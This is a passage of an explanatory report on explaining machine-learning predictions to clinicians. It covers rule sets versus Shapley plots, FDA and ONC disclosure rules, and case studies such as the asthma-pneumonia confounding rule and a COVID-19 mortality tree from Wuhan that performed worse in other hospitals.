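| What the clinician needs | Path from one tree in a forest | Short rule set used as the model | Shapley plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs behind the prediction | Only those on the path | All | All, unless the plot shows only the top few |
| How the logic applied to this patient | Exact for that tree, but not for the forest | Complete | Size and direction of each effect, without cut-offs |
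| Missing or doubtful inputs | Only if the software marks them | Only if the software marks them | Only if the software marks them |
| Training population and test results | No | No | No |

Rules come closest to the FDA's idea of clear logic, since one of the agency's examples is matching a patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline. A doctor can compare "age over 65 and systolic blood pressure below 90" with the patient's record and with medical knowledge. A rule from a fragment method such as Ada-WHIPS allows the same comparison, but the doctor also needs the rule's coverage and precision, because the rule describes only part of the ensemble.

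A Shapley plot is harder to compare with a guideline, and its numbers are easy to misread. The guide *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* uses a forest to predict heart disease. For one patient, the type of chest pain lowered the predicted risk by 15 percentage points, and the ST slope, part of the heart tracing, raised it by 14. All the features together lowered it from the average of about 53% to about 34%. That is a drop of about 19 percentage points, which the guide describes as a risk about 36% lower than average. A doctor who mistook the 36% for percentage points would put the patient's risk below 20%. The guide also warns that Shapley values can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, whose predictions a doctor is most likely to want explained.

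None of the three shows whether the model works on the doctor's own patients. To judge that, the doctor needs evidence about the training data and the tests, which a federal program had required developers to disclose.

### Disclosure in health-record software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the program that certifies electronic health-record software. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, validation and performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users had to get a plain-language description and developers had to disclose the use of certain demographic and social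 data.

ONC has now removed these requirements in a final rule known as HTI-5, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The rule was published on October 28 and takes effect on December 27, 2026, although a few provisions start on January 1. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it eliminates the AI "model card", a common name for these disclosures. Developers also no longer have to apply risk management to their predictive tools as a condition of certification, as Nonalgorithmic notes.

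ONC's proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because a hospital could use the disclosures to choose between products even if no doctor opened them at the bedside.

The source attributes described the model as a whole and didn't explain individual predictions, so rules and Shapley plots can't replace them. The FDA recommends much of the same information under the fourth criterion, so developers who want to avoid device regulation still have a reason to provide it. If developers don't provide it, hospitals may have to ask for it in their contracts.

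EU law has no matching exemption for software that a clinician can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for the diagnosis, prediction or treatment of disease. Software that informs such decisions is at least class IIa, which requires an assessment by an outside body, and is in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A developer couldn't avoid regulation by replacing an ensemble with ten readable rules, though the rules might make the safety evidence easier to assess. The AI Act adds a duty to disclose a system's purpose and limitations, on the same uncertain timetable as for credit scoring.

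### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

The best-known medical argument for readable rules comes from a 1990s project that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in a 2015 paper on intelligible models. The project predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. One method learned the rule "if the patient has asthma, then the risk of death is lower".

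The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Suppose 15% of patients with asthma would die with ordinary hospital care, compared with 10% of other patients, and intensive care reduces the 15% to 6%. The death rate in the records is then 6% with asthma and 10% without it, and an accurate model will learn that difference. Its predictions stay accurate as long as hospitals keep sending these patients to intensive care. If a hospital used the rule to send them home instead, their risk of death would rise to 15% or more.

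The team noticed this mistake because the rule was readable, although *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* presents it as the mistake of a black-box model. The project's neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77. But they had learned from the same records, so they had probably picked up the same pattern, and nobody could check them for other patterns like it. The team decided the networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

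A Shapley plot could also have revealed the problem by showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but only if someone had looked at the plot for a patient with asthma. Anyone reading the rule set would come across the rule about asthma.

Doctors recognized this rule as wrong because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They could easily miss a rule that treatment had distorted in the same way if it matched what they expected. Deleting asthma from the data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model could learn the same pattern from wheezing or inhaler prescriptions.

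### A COVID-19 tree outside Wuhan

A tree can be readable and medically plausible and still work badly in another hospital. In 2020, Li Yan and colleagues published *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, based on patients at a hospital in Wuhan, China. They used boosted trees to select three blood tests, then fitted a single small tree:

1. If lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), a marker of tissue damage, is 365 units per liter or more, predict death.
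2. Otherwise, if C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, is below 41.2 milligrams per liter, predict survival.
3. Otherwise, if lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of white blood cells, predict survival.
4. Otherwise, predict death.

The tree was more than 90% accurate in Wuhan, and all three tests it uses make medical sense. Researchers in New York, the Netherlands and France then tried it on their own patients and found it less accurate. The New York group concluded that it had limited clinical utility, and the French group concluded that it had limited applicability in intensive care.

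Timing explains part of the difference. Yan and colleagues trained the tree on each patient's last available blood sample, which could come shortly before death or discharge. By then, the results often reflect an outcome that is already close. A doctor most needs a prediction earlier, at admission.

The Wuhan patients were also unusually likely to die. Of the 375 patients used to develop the model, 174 (46%) died. If the tree correctly identified 90% of those who die and 90% of those who survive, 88% of its predictions of death would be correct at that death rate. In a hospital where 20% of patients die, only 69% would be correct, even though the tree would still correctly identify 90% of each group.

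Doctors could not have found these problems by reading the four lines, because they would have needed to know when staff took the blood samples and how sick the patients were. The FDA recommends providing this kind of background, and the source attributes covered it.

### An intensive-care scorecard

*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* presents its extracted rules as a scorecard, like the scoring systems hospitals already use, and applies it to the length of stay in intensive care. The model adds a fixed contribution for each rule a patient satisfies, so staff can follow the whole calculation.

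The scorecard includes a rule about ventilators. Suppose it adds three days to the predicted stay of patients on a ventilator. A hospital could use the rule to plan beds, because ventilated patients tend to be sicker and stay longer. But the three days aren't the effect of the ventilator. Taking a patient off it would shorten the predicted stay without healing their lungs, and could be fatal. To estimate the ventilator's effect, researchers would need a randomized trial or a careful comparison of equally sick patients.

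If the data record only whether a patient was ever on a ventilator, the association could run partly in the other direction, because patients with long stays have had more time to need one. A low score may also predict an early death rather than a quick recovery, because a patient who dies on the first day has a very short stay.

The asthma rule looked wrong to doctors, but a rule that links ventilators to longer stays looks right, so readers may be quicker to assume that ventilators cause the longer stays. Both rules would be equally misleading if taken as advice.

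### Reading 2,757 rules one by one

Some researchers skip the selection step and extract every rule from part of a forest. In *Functional Depth Biomarkers Distinguish Lung Squamous Cell Carcinoma from Lung Adenocarcinoma*, Bhadury, Tsang and colleagues (2026) trained forests on data from 996 patients to distinguish the two most common types of non-small cell lung cancer. The 91 features describe how pairs of signaling pathways (chains of reactions in cells, not paths through a tree) interact within each tumor.

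The first 20 trees of one 1,500-tree forest gave 2,757 rules, all different. The median rule had 12 conditions, and only 44 rules (about 1.6%) had three or fewer. A clinician reading one rule every 30 seconds would need 23 hours to read these rules. If the other trees were similar, the whole forest contained about 207,000 rules. The forest was 69% accurate on 298 new patients.

Because the rules don't repeat, a reader can't use repetition to decide which ones matter. This doesn't prove that the trees disagree, since two paths in the same tree always differ, and exact matches between trees are rare without rounded cut-offs, especially with 12 conditions per rule. Rounding the cut-offs, as SIRUS does, and counting shorter fragments of the rules would show whether the trees share any logic.

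Bhadury and colleagues justified stopping at 20 trees by noting that the rules used nearly all the features, including the 50 most important. This shows which features the trees use, but not that the rules represent how the other 1,480 trees vote.

A clinician needs a short rule's coverage and precision to tell whether it describes a common pattern or a handful of patients. One rule, from a second forest trained on a different description of the tumors, predicts adenocarcinoma if one measure is at most 0.153 and another is at most 0.319. The researchers suggest a biological meaning for it, but they recorded only each rule's conditions, prediction and length. The first forest's trees averaged 138 leaves for 698 training patients, or about five patients per leaf.

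More usefully, the study counts how often features occur together across all the extracted rules. Even these patterns depend on how the researchers described the tumors, since only four of the 15 most important features were the same in both forests.

A doctor couldn't check the measures at the bedside either. They come from gene activity that another model predicted from images of tissue slides. The FDA counts pathology images as medical images, so a US product that analyzed the slides would fail the first criterion, even if its rules were easy to read.

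### Cut-offs, units and missing tests

Cut-offs learned from data may not match the ones clinicians use. A tree might split fasting glucose at 129 milligrams per deciliter, although the usual threshold for diabetes is 126. A doctor may wonder whether the difference means anything, and it often doesn't. Developers can restrict the algorithm to guideline cut-offs before it grows the trees, then check how much accuracy they lose. Rounding the cut-offs afterwards is riskier, because the changed model hasn't been tested.

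Units can cause worse errors. Creatinine is a measure of kidney function, and a level of 1.5 milligrams per deciliter equals about 133 micromoles per liter. If the rule's cut-off is in milligrams per deciliter and the hospital's system supplies micromoles per liter, almost every patient will exceed it. Laboratories also measure LDH in different ways with different normal ranges, so 365 units in Wuhan may not mean the same thing elsewhere. A rule should therefore state the unit and, where it matters, the type of test.

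Missing tests are common because doctors usually order a test only when they see a reason to. A model may learn that patients without a lactate result are at low risk, since doctors often order lactate when they suspect sepsis. If the hospital starts testing everyone, that pattern disappears. If the software fills in a missing result with a typical value, the path looks as though someone had measured it, so the software should mark every value it has filled in.

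Sufficient reasons are especially useful when a test result is missing. Suppose the software fills in a missing lactate result and predicts low risk. If a sufficient reason for that prediction doesn't include lactate, no lactate result could change the prediction, and the doctor doesn't need to order the test just to update it. If every sufficient reason includes lactate, some result would change the prediction, and the doctor should know that before relying on it.

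The extraction method used for the intensive-care scorecard can also limit missing data. The number of different features in each rule can count toward the method's budget, which favors rules that need fewer measurements.

### Small groups, drift and privacy

A rule that covers few patients can look more certain than it is. If a rule covers 12 patients and all 12 died, its precision is 100%, but the true death rate among such patients could plausibly be as low as 78% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). A rule that covers many patients can still be unreliable for some of them. Suppose a rule covers 1,000 patients and is right for 95% of the 900 in one ethnic group and 45% of the 100 in another. A doctor who sees only the overall precision of 90% can't tell that the rule is wrong more often than right for the second group. The FDA recommends giving doctors enough detail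 on validation to identify groups in which the algorithm is untested or its performance varies widely.

Medical practice also changes after researchers train a model, which is one form of drift. The Wuhan tree predates vaccines and the evidence that the steroid dexamethasone reduces deaths from severe COVID-19. Rules make some kinds of drift easy to monitor, because a hospital can compare each rule's current coverage and outcomes with the original figures. Suppose a rule originally covered 8% of patients, 40% of whom died. If it now covers 15%, the hospital may be seeing different patients or using a different test. If it still covers 8%, or 80 of 1,000 patients, but only 25% of them die, the drop is 2.7 times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation and treatment may have improved.

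A successful rule can itself cause drift. If doctors give more intensive treatment to the patients it flags, fewer of them will die, and a model refitted on the new records may then predict a low risk for these patients. The asthma rule arose in the same way, except that here the model would have prompted the extra treatment. Hospitals therefore need to record which patients received extra care because of a prediction.

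Low coverage also puts privacy at risk. Suppose a published rule predicts HIV infection for women aged 32 who take a particular drug, and it covers one training patient. Anyone who knows that a woman with those characteristics was in the study can learn her diagnosis. The same is true if the rule covers five patients and all five have the infection.

A minimum group size helps protect patients' privacy, but readers can sometimes combine rules to learn one patient's outcome. If a rule covers 11 patients, 4 of whom died, and adding a condition leaves 10 patients, 3 of whom died, then the excluded patient died. Differential privacy, which Allana and colleagues studied, guards against this but changes some explanations.

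A hospital can't just delete every rare rule, because a combination of symptoms that affects few patients may be the one doctors most need to recognize. It could show such rules only to staff who already have access to the records, and leave them out of published versions until data from other hospitals increase the number of patients each rule covers.
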